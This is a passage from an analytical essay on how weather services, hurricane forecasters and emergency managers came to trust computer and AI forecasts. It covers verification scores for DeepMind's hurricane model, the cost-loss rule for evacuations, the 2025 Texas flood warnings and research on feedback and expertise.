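| United States | 1955 | 1955 |
| Japan | 1959 | 1959 |
| Canada | 1963 | 1963 |
| United Kingdom | 1959 | 1965 |

Four of the five began in the year they got a computer, so access to a machine probably mattered more than forecasters' opinions of the idea. But opinions affected who got a machine. Leaders of Canada's weather centre did not believe in the method, and the country made progress only because a research director, Michael Kwizak, kept pressing for resources. Sweden's civilian weather institute was sceptical too, so the meteorologist Carl-Gustaf Rossby persuaded the air force to pay. In September 1954, during an exercise involving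 45,000 troops, the computer's forecasts did much better than conventional ones. The civilian institute didn't run its own computer forecasts until 1961.

Reginald Sutcliffe, who led the British research, wrote in 1956 that if machines succeeded, "one satisfying profession will be lost to man". His lack of enthusiasm doesn't fully explain Britain's delay, because Britain also had a slow computer and had chosen a more demanding kind of model. A new director, John Mason, arrived in 1965 and announced that regular forecasts would start within a month, although his staff wanted another 6 to 12 months. The first forecast, which he presented to the press, was the best for several months. It could easily have been a bad one, and a single forecast, good or bad, is little evidence of a model's average accuracy.

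### Why doubts about surface weather lasted

Forecasters who accepted the computer's prediction of the winds at 5.5 km still had to decide whether it would rain in a given city. *Numerical Weather Prediction* (Shuman, 1977) reviews the first two decades of American computer forecasts. The skill of 36-hour forecasts of the circulation at that height rose from about 30% to 60%, and circulation forecasts became useful about six days ahead instead of three. Forecasts of whether it would rain improved gradually until the mid-1960s and then levelled off for about ten years.

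Forecasts of how much rain would fall improved sharply around 1960, when the national centre created a special group of meteorologists to use the computer's output. The forecasts then improved little for 15 years, partly because rain comes at the end of a long chain of processes, and errors at each stage multiply. The main model's grid was also too coarse. Heavy rain often falls in bands about 100 km wide, but in the mid-1960s the grid points were more than 300 km apart. It was therefore reasonable for forecasters to rely on the model for upper winds but doubt its rain forecasts.

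Swedish forecasters had a written guide that advised them generally to accept the computer's forecast, because it was known to be more accurate than theirs, but listed the situations in which it tended to go wrong. Drastic changes in the forecast from one day to the next were awkward to explain to the public, so the guide recommended keeping the published forecast as consistent as possible and explaining any discrepancy.

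Statistical correction gradually reduced the need for such judgements. The early models predicted pressure patterns and winds but not, for example, the next day's maximum temperature in a particular town. In *Operational NWP Postprocessing* (2020), Glahn, who helped develop the corrections, describes two ways of producing such local forecasts.

William Klein, a Weather Bureau researcher, championed the "perfect prog" method. It uses past observations to find how surface weather depends on conditions higher in the atmosphere, then applies that relationship to a forecast of those conditions, as if the forecast were perfect. In 1948 Klein tested a forerunner of the method on winter rainfall in the Tennessee Valley. He got the category of rainfall right about two-thirds of the time when he used maps of observed pressure patterns, but only a quarter of the time when he used maps of the patterns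 forecasters had predicted.

Model Output Statistics compares a model's past forecasts with the surface weather that followed and uses the comparison to correct for the model's consistent errors. A forecaster who subtracts two degrees because a model's forecasts are usually too warm for one valley is making the same sort of correction by hand. When a formula makes that correction automatically, the forecaster has less reason to change the corrected forecast.

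The method needs a long run of forecasts from one unchanging model, but the modellers kept changing theirs. Glahn adds that senior managers were not interested in collecting the data. By the mid-1960s the Weather Bureau was not sending any centrally prepared statistical forecasts to its field offices. The work gained status in 1965, when George Cressman, who had led the joint unit, became the bureau's director. He soon put Klein in charge of the laboratory doing it.

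### Routine scoring and ensembles

The Weather Bureau was recording the accuracy of its forecasts before it had a computer. *The National Meteorological Center's historical 36- (30-) hour S1 score record* (Hirano, 1992) traces one of its regular scores, for forecasts of the pressure pattern, back to 1947. The computer's supporters could therefore compare its forecasts with years of forecasts made by people, a kind of comparison that would be impossible in most courts.

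The national centre kept scoring forecasts after the computer's had proved better. *Skill of Medium Range Forecasts* (Hughes, 1990) describes its yearly charts of "man and machine" scores for forecasts 3 to 10 days ahead. According to Morone and Gillis, people who interpreted the models' output consistently made the forecasts more accurate. Morone and Gillis worked for the weather service and may have been inclined to favour its forecasters, but the service had scored both kinds of forecast for years, so their claim also had records behind it. In the mid-Atlantic bail study, by contrast, most judges made worse decisions than the algorithm.

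*Maturity of Operational Numerical Weather Prediction* says that the media and the public did not clearly recognise how much forecasts had improved, because the progress was steady, with no sudden leap. Professionals came to rely more on the models anyway. The intelligence official who thought a few dramatic successes would do more for forecasting than a study of accuracy may have been right about policymakers, but weather forecasters don't seem to have needed dramatic successes.

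Ensembles help a forecaster judge whether to believe today's forecast, which average scores can't show. A weather centre runs a model many times from slightly different starting states, and the spread of the results shows how sensitive the forecast is to errors in the measurements. In Geelhart's example from Missoula, Montana, in January 2020, the ensemble's snowfall forecasts agreed closely for the first 36 hours and then spread out widely, with many far above the main model's forecast. A forecaster could have relied on the model for the first day and a half and been much more cautious after that.

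### The National Hurricane Center's scores

The National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the weather service, scores its own forecasts and the models its forecasters consult. Every six hours during a storm, a forecaster predicts the storm's position and maximum wind for up to 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare these predictions with a reconstruction of each storm's path and strength. The baseline for position forecasts is a simple statistical model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere.

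Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, examined 240 official forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025. The average error in a storm's predicted position rose from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours. At 48 hours it was 53.4 nautical miles, 72% lower than the baseline's 190.6. The improvement over the baseline was smallest at 12 hours, at 52%. Over the past couple of decades, errors have fallen by about 75% for forecasts one to three days ahead and by 60–70% for those four and five days ahead.

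The centre does less well at predicting a hurricane's strength. In 2025, its 48-hour forecasts of wind speed were off by an average of 13.7 knots, well above the official target of 10. This was partly because the storms were unusually hard to predict, with many strengthening very fast. The centre also narrowly missed its target for position, and it published both failures.

Beating the baseline by 72% shows that the whole system works, but not that the forecaster adds anything to the models. Some critics argue that the centre should instead measure its forecasters against a combination of the models. From 2023 to 2025, the official track forecasts were about as accurate as the best combinations. They were better than any single model, with about 5% more skill than the best one for most lead times.

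### DeepMind's model in 2025

In June 2025 Google DeepMind introduced an AI model designed for hurricanes. Its developers trained it on global weather data and 45 years of storm records, according to WPLG Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025). Like a physical model, an AI model starts with the present state of the atmosphere, but it then applies patterns learned from past weather instead of solving physical equations, which makes it much faster.

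The Hurricane Center worked with DeepMind on the model. Wallace Hogsett, then the centre's science and operations officer, explained its approach in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (February 2026). Staff and outside partners tested AI tools before using them for real forecasts. As forecasters gained experience during the 2025 season, they began to consult the AI models alongside the older ones. Hogsett described 2024 and 2025 as a period of learning and "building trust".

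The table shows average errors in nautical miles for Atlantic storms in 2025. It includes only forecasts for which every model in the comparison was available. HCCA is a formula that combines several models according to their past performance and corrects their biases.

| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 193 |
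| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 170 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 135 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 103 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 78 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 59 |

Cangialosi and colleagues say that DeepMind's model slightly outperformed the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours, but "slightly" fits only the 12-hour forecasts. From 24 to 72 hours, the model's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official ones. If official errors fell by 75% over 20 years, they fell by an average of nearly 7% a year, so a 16% reduction equals about two and a half years of progress.

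The comparison was fair to the forecasters because it used a version of the model's forecast that they could have had in time. A model run often finishes too late for the forecast it is meant to inform, so the centre scores a version adjusted from the previous run. The forecasters could therefore have done better on average by copying DeepMind's track, but they could not have known this in June, when the model had no record in live use. The 135 forecasts at 48 hours came from only about a dozen storms, and forecasts of the same storm tend to be right or wrong together.

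In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast for the first 36 hours, and its errors were 27% smaller at 96 hours. It predicted the strength of Atlantic storms about as well as the forecasters did.

Yet in the February interview, Hogsett encouraged everyone to focus on the centre's own forecast, which he said was the most skilful and consistent, "surpassing any individual model forecast". The verification report dated 30 March contradicts this for Atlantic track forecasts in 2025. Preliminary figures from James Franklin, a retired chief forecaster at the centre, had already put DeepMind's model ahead of the other models by early November.

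Hogsett was talking about performance over multiple storms and forecasts, and his claim fits the three-year comparison, which did not include DeepMind's model. He also counted consistency, not just accuracy. But the public would probably have taken him to mean that no model had been more accurate than the centre the year before. The centre has an obvious reason to want people to follow one official forecast during an emergency instead of choosing among models. Within weeks, though, anyone could use its published scores to check the claim.

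### The 2026 season

*The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by 6 September 2026, DeepMind's model was again ahead of the official track forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days. These figures, which Franklin had also compiled, cover both the Pacific and the Atlantic, which had not yet had a hurricane that year. In 2025, the model was slightly behind the official forecasts at five days in the Atlantic but 22% better in the eastern Pacific, so much of the apparent improvement in 2026 may come from where the storms were.

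HCCA was the best at predicting storms' strength, while DeepMind's model was about as accurate as the official forecast. In 2025, a European AI model predicted storms' tracks well but predicted their strength less accurately than the simple baseline. Its developers introduced a correction in August 2026, much as forecasters in the 1960s had corrected physical models.

Hurricane Isaias, in October, was a clear success for the AI models. Most physical models initially predicted a track towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly favoured the Florida Panhandle. Forecasters relied on DeepMind's model without deferring to it. EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026) describes how the centre moved its official track east on 7 October, though not as far as DeepMind's or HCCA's. That evening it continued to give those two greater weight. Isaias came ashore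 near Destin, Florida, two days later.

Lowry (2026), in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*, reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, three days ahead. The main European and American physical ensembles put landfall at least a day late. AI ensembles from Europe and from NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, also predicted the track better than their physical counterparts. NOAA had introduced its AI ensemble only in December 2025. The analysis came from HurriLab, a company Hogsett founded in June after leaving the centre, so he now has a commercial interest in the field. The centre's own blended forecast still predicted the storm's strength better than DeepMind's model did.

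These are results for part of a season and one memorable hurricane. The centre has not yet published its full verification for 2026.

### Accuracy and consistency

Forecasters sometimes choose not to follow a model fully, because its forecasts can change sharply from one run to the next and people making costly preparations need a forecast that doesn't keep reversing. Lowry says the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady.

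Suppose a storm will come ashore 80 km east of a town. A model predicts the landfall in six successive runs, and a forecaster moves the official forecast halfway towards each new prediction. The table shows the predicted distance east of the town, in kilometres:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 80 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Official forecast | 0 | 40 | 25 | 53 | 66 | 73 |

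The model is off by 25 km on average and the official forecast by 37 km. But the model's predictions move a total of 220 km back and forth, while the official forecast moves only 103 km. Whether the steadier forecast is worth the extra 12 km of error depends on how disruptive it is for people to change their plans.

A forecaster may believe a model and still depart from it for a reason that the accuracy score doesn't measure, just as a judge may accept a risk score but set a stricter limit. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, for example, DeepMind's model had much smaller errors than the official forecast, but its predictions initially jumped around far more.

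The wish for consistency can also serve as an excuse for forecasters who are too slow to trust a good model. One could test this by using a formula to apply the same smoothing to DeepMind's tracks. If the smoothed tracks were as steady as the official ones and still more accurate, consistency would not explain the difference in accuracy.

### Ten years and one season

| | Physical models | AI models |
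|---|---|---|
| Early demonstrations | 1950 | About 2022 |
| Regular forecasts | 1955 | June 2025, for DeepMind's hurricane model |
| Useful to forecasters | 1958 | During the 2025 season |
| Better than forecasters at some tasks | By 1960 | During the 2025 season |

The 2022 date comes from WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) and refers to AI weather models in general. Physical models took about ten years to go from a demonstration to beating forecasters at some tasks, and AI models took about three. Counting from the first regular forecasts, physical models took five years and AI models took a few months. Forecasters seem to have accepted the AI models almost as quickly as the scores came in.

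Much of the difference is due to work that weather services had already done. The AI models need a reliable picture of the present atmosphere, and weather services had spent 70 years learning to produce one for their physical models. Most current AI models were also trained on "reanalysis" data, a consistent reconstruction of decades of past weather from observations. An AI model in 1955 would have had neither, and could not have done what DeepMind's model did in 2025.

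The Hurricane Center could also judge a new model fairly, because it already scored every model on the same storms, at the same lead times and against the same baseline. Its forecasters were used to comparing models that disagreed, so they could give a new one a little weight at first and more as its forecasts proved accurate. Trying the new model carried little risk because the older models kept running, as manual forecasting had in the 1950s, and a person still issued the forecast.

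AI models, however, are harder to understand than the models of 1958, whose equations forecasters could at least read. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) quotes the hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, who said that not knowing why the AI model was right made him and his colleagues "a little uncomfortable." Some of the officials interviewed about intelligence forecasting also wanted explanations, and the lack of them may have put readers off. Forecasters at the Hurricane Center still gave the AI model considerable weight without an explanation, perhaps because they could see how it had done in the previous storm.

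Private companies also have a bigger role. The joint unit ran its own model, but the Hurricane Center's best track guidance now comes from Google. In 2025, forecasts from some AI models did not always arrive in time for forecasters to use, and Google DeepMind's model was unavailable for the first two Atlantic storms.

AI models also change so quickly that a score from last season may describe a version nobody uses any more. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update them within months or even weeks, while physical models change once a year at best. Glahn's group faced the same problem in the 1960s, when models changed too quickly for the group to build up the sample it needed for statistical correction. Developers can test a new version on old storms, which is faster than waiting for new ones, but the results will overstate its accuracy if it was trained on those storms. All the current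 versions of DeepMind's model scored about the same on Isaias, which is reassuring, but Isaias is only one storm.

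## How emergency managers came to act on weather forecasts

Forecasters at the Hurricane Center can follow a model for a whole season and check its scores before they rely on it. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate a town mostly hears from a forecaster, who explains what is likely to happen and how sure they are.

Trusting a model is different from trusting the people who interpret it. A manager who knows nothing about models may order an evacuation because a forecaster she has worked with for ten years advises it. Another may study a model's output online but ignore the local forecast office because it wrongly predicted two ice storms. The first manager still depends on the model indirectly, since different output would have changed the forecaster's advice. But she can't easily tell whether the forecaster relies on the model too much or too little, so her trust is warranted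 only if the forecaster's judgement is good.

### Decision support briefings

The National Weather Service calls its forecast advice to officials "impact-based decision support". Its former director Uccellini writes in *Restructuring the National Weather Service* that the agency made this a goal in its 2011 strategic plan. A 2017 law wrote this work into statute and required each local forecast office to have a warning coordination meteorologist, who works with emergency managers during and between storms. According to the agency's *Impact-Based Decision Support Services for NWS Core Partners* (2023), most of the people it advises are public officials responsible for emergencies or water supplies. Broadcasters are included only because they pass warnings on.

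Forecasters are supposed to explain how the weather will affect people. Light snow at rush hour, with the temperature falling fast, will probably cause more trouble than light snow on a mild Saturday afternoon, even if a model predicts the same amount for both.

The National Weather Service's *Impact-Based Decision Support Products and Services Specifications* (2024) says a briefing should contain at least a short explanation of the forecast and its likely effects, with a graphic. Forecasters can add their reasoning, their confidence and "what if" scenarios. For smaller groups of officials, they should also highlight the officials' own decision thresholds, such as the wind speed at which a county closes a bridge. They send briefings by email or video, present them online and take questions, or go to the emergency operations centre. Briefings therefore give officials the reasons behind a forecast,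 which many readers of the intelligence agencies' crowd forecasts wanted, and relate it to a decision they already have to make.

Forecasters may also contact an official directly when they expect the weather to cross one of the official's thresholds. Their instructions are to keep trying until someone confirms receiving the message, and to use email only as a last resort unless the official prefers it.

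### When a 10% chance is enough

Suppose that evacuating a district costs $2 million, and that if a flood comes, having evacuated will avoid $20 million of losses. The reasoning is the same as for moving diplomats' families before a possible war. If p is the probability of the flood, evacuating is worthwhile when

20p > 2

which means when p is above 10%. In general, an official should act when the probability is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss avoided. Meteorologists call this the cost-loss rule. The loss includes only what acting would prevent, so if the flood will wreck the same buildings whether or not people leave, the buildings don't count.

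An official who follows this rule will often seem to be wrong. If the official evacuates 100 times when the chance of a flood is 10%, about 10 floods will come and about 90 of the evacuations will be unnecessary. The evacuations cost $200 million and avoid $200 million of losses, so the county breaks even. At 30%, the county avoids far more in losses than it spends, but about seven in ten evacuations are still unnecessary. Voters who notice only the unnecessary ones may think the official is incompetent.

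The rule works only if the forecasts are well calibrated. If floods follow only 5% of the forecasts that give a 10% chance, the 100 evacuations still cost $200 million but avoid only $100 million in losses.

Waiting for a more certain forecast can also be a mistake. Suppose that two days before a storm, the chance of a flood is 15% and an evacuation would avoid the full $20 million in losses. Twelve hours before the storm, the chance has risen to 40%, but so little time is left that an evacuation would avoid only $4 million. The chance of a flood needed to justify evacuating has therefore risen from 10% to 50%. The official should have evacuated two days before the storm, because an evacuation is no longer worth its cost.

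A flood warning doesn't include a probability that each official can compare with their own threshold for acting. Everyone gets the same warning, although closing a low road causes very little disruption and emptying a hospital causes a great deal. This is one reason a briefing can be more useful than a warning alone.

### How coastal officials decide on evacuations

Few emergency managers seem to weigh costs in this way, at least explicitly. In *Local Emergency Management Agencies' Hurricane Evacuation Decision Making and Population Warning*, Chen, Yeates and colleagues report a 2024 survey of 44 agencies in hurricane-prone coastal areas. When asked what they considered in deciding whether to issue an evacuation warning, 41 chose the Hurricane Center's watches and warnings, 41 the storm surge forecast and 37 the time an evacuation would take. Only four chose the cost to the government, four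 the cost to businesses and four the cost to households. Eleven were concerned about false alarms.

Some agencies may have settled the question of cost years earlier, when they wrote their plans. Others may leave it to elected leaders, or may not want to tell a researcher that they think about money when lives are at risk. Also, only about 21% of those invited to take the survey responded.

The agencies used an average of six sources of information about an approaching hurricane. Nearly all used HURREVAC, a program for planning hurricane evacuations. The Hurricane Center's website was used by 36 agencies, the local forecast office by 33, and the weather service's chat system by 28. So most managers look at forecasts themselves as well as listening to a forecaster. Several of their sources probably carry the same official forecast, so the sources are less independent than they seem.

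A manager who is convinced by a forecast usually still has to convince the jurisdiction's chief executive before issuing an evacuation warning. Only one agency said its staff could issue one without consulting the chief executive. Fifteen said the chief executive would approve their recommendation with few or no questions, which is close to deference, but to experienced staff rather than to a model. Another 15 expected a thorough discussion first. About half of the agencies expected approval within half an hour, and another 40% expected it to take up to an hour. In a flash flood, an hour may be most of the time available, though it matters little when a hurricane is two days away.

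The WxEM Project's *Wave 4*, a national survey with more than 300 responses, asked emergency managers how they pass forecasts on to elected leaders, first responders and the public. Some relay a forecast almost unchanged, while others rewrite it extensively for their audience. A mayor may therefore be relying on model output that a forecaster has interpreted and an emergency manager has then rewritten.

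Managers in the survey stressed knowing people before an emergency. One thought collaboration worked when people knew one another's responsibilities "prior to the day of event", and another blamed failures on contacts who kept changing. The Natural Hazards Center describes similar findings by Caerwyn Hartten, who interviewed officials responsible for emergency alerts in the western United States. The officials considered strong relationships with the weather service and other federal agencies essential for coordinating before a wildfire. These findings are good evidence that officials value forecasters they know, but don't show that officials make better decisions as a result.

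### False alarms and missed events

*When Uncertainty is Certain* draws on interviews with 35 emergency management staff in 14 counties of the southeastern United States, where storms form quickly and varied terrain makes them hard to forecast. The staff had dealt with "null events", in which the predicted weather never came, and with storms that came with little or no notice. At times they also lacked information or saw a situation differently from the forecasters.

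After these experiences, the emergency managers kept using forecasts but changed their procedures so that they could adapt quickly when a forecast turned out to be wrong. The researchers call this attitude "nuanced trust" because the managers assume that forecasts of severe weather are uncertain.

The cost-loss rule helps explain why this is sensible. Putting rescue crews on standby costs far less than an evacuation, so it may be worth doing at a much lower probability of flooding.

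False alarms do more harm if they make people less willing to leave the next time. An official can treat this as an extra cost. If each unnecessary evacuation does $1 million of damage to future cooperation, evacuating is worthwhile when

20p > 2 + 1 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 14%. A reasonable fear of false alarms therefore raises the threshold a little in this example, but doesn't justify waiting until the flood is nearly certain.

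It is unclear how much false alarms reduce cooperation. Chen and colleagues also surveyed 680 coastal householders, and about a third had evacuated for a storm that did not strike their neighbourhood. Even so, 74% of all respondents said a mandatory evacuation order would prompt them to leave. This is only weak evidence that people forgive false alarms, because those who had left needlessly may be overrepresented among the other 26%, and people don't always do what they say they will in a survey.

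### The Texas flood of July 2025

On 4 July 2025, flash floods in the Texas Hill Country killed at least 135 people. Kerr County had 117 of the confirmed deaths, and two more people there were still missing a year later. Two official inquiries describe the warnings in detail: the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) and the Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026).

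Forecasters recognised the danger but underestimated the rain. Early on 3 July they expected "isolated flooding", according to SAN's *Weather service under scrutiny over Texas flood forecasts*. Their flood watch that afternoon predicted 1 to 3 inches of rain, with 5 to 7 in isolated places, but about 10 to 15 inches fell over the upper Guadalupe River. Nim Kidd, the head of the state's emergency management agency, complained that the forecasts had not shown the amount of rain that fell there (OPB, 2025). Norcross, in *Understanding and misunderstanding warnings for dangerous weather*, thought the sequence of warnings was about as good as it could have been, given how chaotic the atmosphere is. Both may be right, since forecasters can know that a region is in danger without knowing which valley the worst storm will hit.

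| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 July, 10:00 a.m. | The state holds a video briefing for local officials. Apparently nobody from Kerr County joins. |
| 1:18 p.m. | Forecasters issue a flood watch, which means that flooding is possible but not certain. |
| 2:22 p.m. and 8:32 p.m. | Forecasters email reports to local officials. |
| 4 July, 1:14 a.m. | Forecasters issue a flash flood warning, which goes to mobile phones. |
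| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt. |
| 3:38–3:43 a.m. | Forecasters phone the county's emergency coordinator twice, with no answer, and the sheriff's office three times, but the calls disconnect. |
| 4:03 a.m. | Forecasters declare a flash flood emergency, a very rare step. |
| 4:32 a.m. | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office, where staff are too busy with incoming calls to talk for long. |
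| 5:10 a.m. | The river at Hunt peaks at 37.5 feet. |
| 6:19 a.m. | Forecasters reach the coordinator. |

Hunt had 106 minutes between the flash flood warning and the flood, well above the weather service's goal of 65. Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, had only 26 minutes. Forecasters had issued a river flood warning for Kerrville at 3:33 a.m., but warnings of that type don't go to phones.

NOAA, the weather service's parent agency, objected that the goal was meant as an average and should not be compared with single warnings. The local office had averaged 99 minutes of warning across 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July. The inspector general replied that an average hides large differences between communities. The average is the right figure for deciding how far to trust the forecast office, but an official planning an evacuation of Kerrville needs to know that the town may get 26 minutes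 of warning.

The weather service doesn't normally send its least serious kind of flash flood warning to phones. The local office gave all of its flash flood warnings a higher rating so that every one would be sent. This reduced the risk of people missing a flood, but it made the worst floods harder to recognise. The phone message at 3:35 a.m. differed from the one at 1:14 a.m. only in its expiry time, although the rainfall so far had risen from 1–2 inches to 4–8 inches.

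The Texas committees found that forecasters had issued only two flash flood warnings for Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp near Hunt where 28 people died, during its summer seasons between October 2007 and July 2025. They count 34 for 2002–2007, a difference so large that it probably reflects a change in how forecasters drew the warning areas. The low count since 2007 is some evidence that frequent alerts had not taught people at the camp to ignore them, though other parts of the county may have had more warnings.

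### Distrust, absence and authority in Kerr County

The committees wrote that Kerr County's officials "effectively" disregarded the state's alerts and warnings. The evidence mostly suggests that nobody was paying attention to the warnings, rather than that officials doubted them. The coordinator, William Thomas, was sick and on leave he had arranged earlier. He woke at about 2 p.m. on 3 July, checked his phone, saw no sign of unusual risk and went back to rest. The fire marshal was next in line for the role, but nobody was filling in for Thomas that night. A state official who tried to reach Thomas that day did not know he was off duty. The county judge, an elected official who directs emergency management outside the towns, was away at his lake house.

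A more accurate forecast sent to the same people would probably have changed little. A much more alarming one might have helped, but only if it had led someone to track down the coordinator or his replacement that evening.

The case of the sheriff, Larry Leitha, is harder to judge. He said that, given the information he had, he went to bed with "no idea to elevate the preparedness posture". He may have missed the flood watch or thought it was routine. Either way, the county's plan required "increased readiness" during a flood watch, which could mean monitoring the situation more closely, checking known trouble spots and putting out warning signs. These steps were easy enough to be worth taking even when the probability of a flood was low. A flash flood warning required "high readiness", which could include evacuating low-lying areas. The county had already decided how to respond to a forecast,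 but had not made sure that someone would be awake to do it.

State officials and forecasters were on duty, but Texas law leaves evacuation orders to local officials. Kidd's state agency can only coordinate and support them, and it can't make them attend its briefings. It began activating emergency resources on 2 July, and by the next day these included rescue boats and helicopters. Kidd later criticised the forecasts, but his agency had acted on them, which is good evidence that they were accurate enough to justify some preparation.

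The comparison is a little unfair to the county, because putting rescue crews on alert is easier than moving hundreds of campers. The committees are made up of state legislators and relied partly on Kidd's testimony, but the forecasters' call logs and the county's written plan don't depend on his account.

Forecasters also needed local officials to tell them what was happening on the South Fork of the Guadalupe above Hunt, where there were no river gauges. When they couldn't reach anyone, they used radar and rain gauges to decide on the 4:03 a.m. emergency. They made their first phone calls almost two and a half hours after the flash flood warning. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did not judge whether they should have called sooner, and an earlier call might not have woken the coordinator.

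The local forecast office had no warning coordination meteorologist during the flood. The last one had left in May under an incentive programme to reduce staff. The remaining staff told the inspector general that the vacancy did not affect their work during the flood, which is plausible for the night itself because they sent the emails and made the calls. It is harder to know what a coordinator might have done in the preceding weeks, such as making sure the county had a night-time contact who would answer. Some county officials also lacked an account on the weather service's chat system, but the vacancy may not be the reason, since it was only about two months old.

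At Camp Mystic, the co-executive director, Dick Eastland, had the authority to act on the warning and was awake when it came. He was checking radar and weather websites on his phone that night, including the weather service's, so there is little reason to think he distrusted forecasts. But under the camp's written instructions, campers were to stay in their cabins during a flood. He began moving children at about 3:00 a.m., and the committees concluded that until then everyone could have walked the short distance to higher ground. He later died trying to save some of the children. He had not told the staff of any flood level at which the camp should evacuate.

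The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the committees said laws passed in 2025 had fixed all but one of the deficiencies their investigators found. The exception was that counsellors had no way to reach the camp's owners during the flood. The committees promised to address this in the session that begins in January 2027.

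## How feedback and checkable outcomes affect trust

Frequent checks against clear outcomes partly explain why institutions come to trust forecasts. Weather services check their forecasts every day and rely on them heavily. By the morning of 4 July 2025, for example, everyone in Kerr County could see how the previous afternoon's rain forecast had turned out. By contrast, a bail judge who jails a defendant never learns what the defendant would have done if released. Courts rarely show judges how the risk scores turned out, and judges often reject the scores. But American intelligence agencies hardly used their well-checked forecasts, and Spanish police followed a tool that almost nobody had checked.

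### When experience makes people accurate

The idea comes from research on experts' own judgement. Psychologists who studied physicists tended to be impressed by experts, while those who studied clinical psychologists tended not to be. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, attributed the disagreement to their choice of fields, because competence depends on the task. His review found real skill in groups including livestock judges, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts.

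The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if people get plentiful and accurate feedback on their judgements, and "wicked" if the feedback is missing or misleading. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of a New York doctor in the early 20th century who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He examined patients by feeling their tongues, and his predictions always came true because he was spreading the disease with his hands. He got plenty of quick, clear feedback, but it misled him about his skill.

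Daniel Kahneman had spent his career showing how often intuition fails, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain reliable clues to what will happen, and the person must have had enough practice, with rapid and clear feedback, to learn those clues. A person's confidence in an intuition is a poor guide to whether it is right.

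None of this is about trust in tools, but an official who sees a tool's predictions and then quickly sees the outcomes can learn when to believe the tool, much as a nurse learns which signs mean that a baby is ill. Feedback may also help by showing officials how good their own guesses are. Kahneman and Klein thought that people who get clear feedback and suffer directly from their errors, such as engineers and weather forecasters, tend to know the limits of their expertise.

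Feedback seems to make people better at predicting who will reoffend. In a 2018 experiment by Dressel and Farid, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, lay people did relatively well at this. They learned immediately after each prediction whether it was right, which no judge does. In later experiments without this feedback, people were considerably less accurate.

Rain forecasts are the classic case of learning from feedback. According to Murphy and Winkler's *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology* (1973), the American weather service began adding probabilities to its public rain forecasts in 1965, and both forecasters and the public resisted at first. Within a decade, the probabilities were an accepted part of the forecast. Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) concluded that forecasters could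 give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

Most people judge their own uncertainty less accurately than weather forecasters do. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed experiments in which people gave ranges that should have contained the true answer 98% of the time. The truth fell outside the range in 20–50% of cases instead of 2%. The paper suggested that weather forecasters did better because they had been giving probabilities daily for several years. That is plausible but unproven, since forecasters also know far more about weather than typical volunteers know about the questions in a psychology experiment.

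What people learn from feedback may not carry over to a slightly different task. In a Denver experiment, Murphy and Winkler asked experienced forecasters for the probability that the temperature would fall within a fixed 9°F range. The temperature fell within the range 66% of the time, less often than the forecasters had expected. Forecasters who could choose the width of the range did better. An agency should therefore be careful about trusting a forecaster or tool on one kind of question because of a good record on another.

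### Five properties of a checkable forecast

"Checkable" covers several different things, and a forecast can have some of them and lack others.

Frequency is how many forecasts with known outcomes a tool produces in a year. A tool that forecasts rain daily for one city produces 365, while one that forecasts the winner of American presidential elections produces one every four years.

Delay is the time between the forecast and the outcome. Tomorrow's rain forecast has a delay of a day. Allegheny County's child-welfare score predicts removals over the next two years, so a screener may have changed jobs before the result is known. A long delay also postpones corrections. The statistician A. P. Dawid points out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a weather forecaster issues forecasts throughout the year rather than all at once. Each forecast can draw on the results of the earlier ones. With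 a two-year delay, officials must use a new tool for two years before they have complete results for even the first week.

An outcome has a clear resolution if people who disagreed about the forecast would agree about what happened. The weather service defined rain as at least 0.01 inch at a given point, usually the official rain gauge. But when Murphy and Winkler surveyed almost 700 forecasters, many had other definitions in mind. They also asked 14 forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at each of five points and the chance of rain anywhere in the area. The chance for the area can't logically be lower than the chance for any of the points, because rain at one point is rain in the area. Yet it was lower than the highest of the five in 59 of 770 cases.

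Independence means that the outcome would have occurred and been observed whatever the official did. The typhoid doctor's predictions fail this condition because he caused the outcomes. Pretrial scores fail it because of selective labels, and a score that predicts removals fails it because the agency decides on the removals. Hogarth and colleagues describe a personnel manager who hires people with high test scores and never sees how the rejected applicants would have done. If the new staff also get excellent mentors, the test will seem to predict good work that is partly due to the mentoring.

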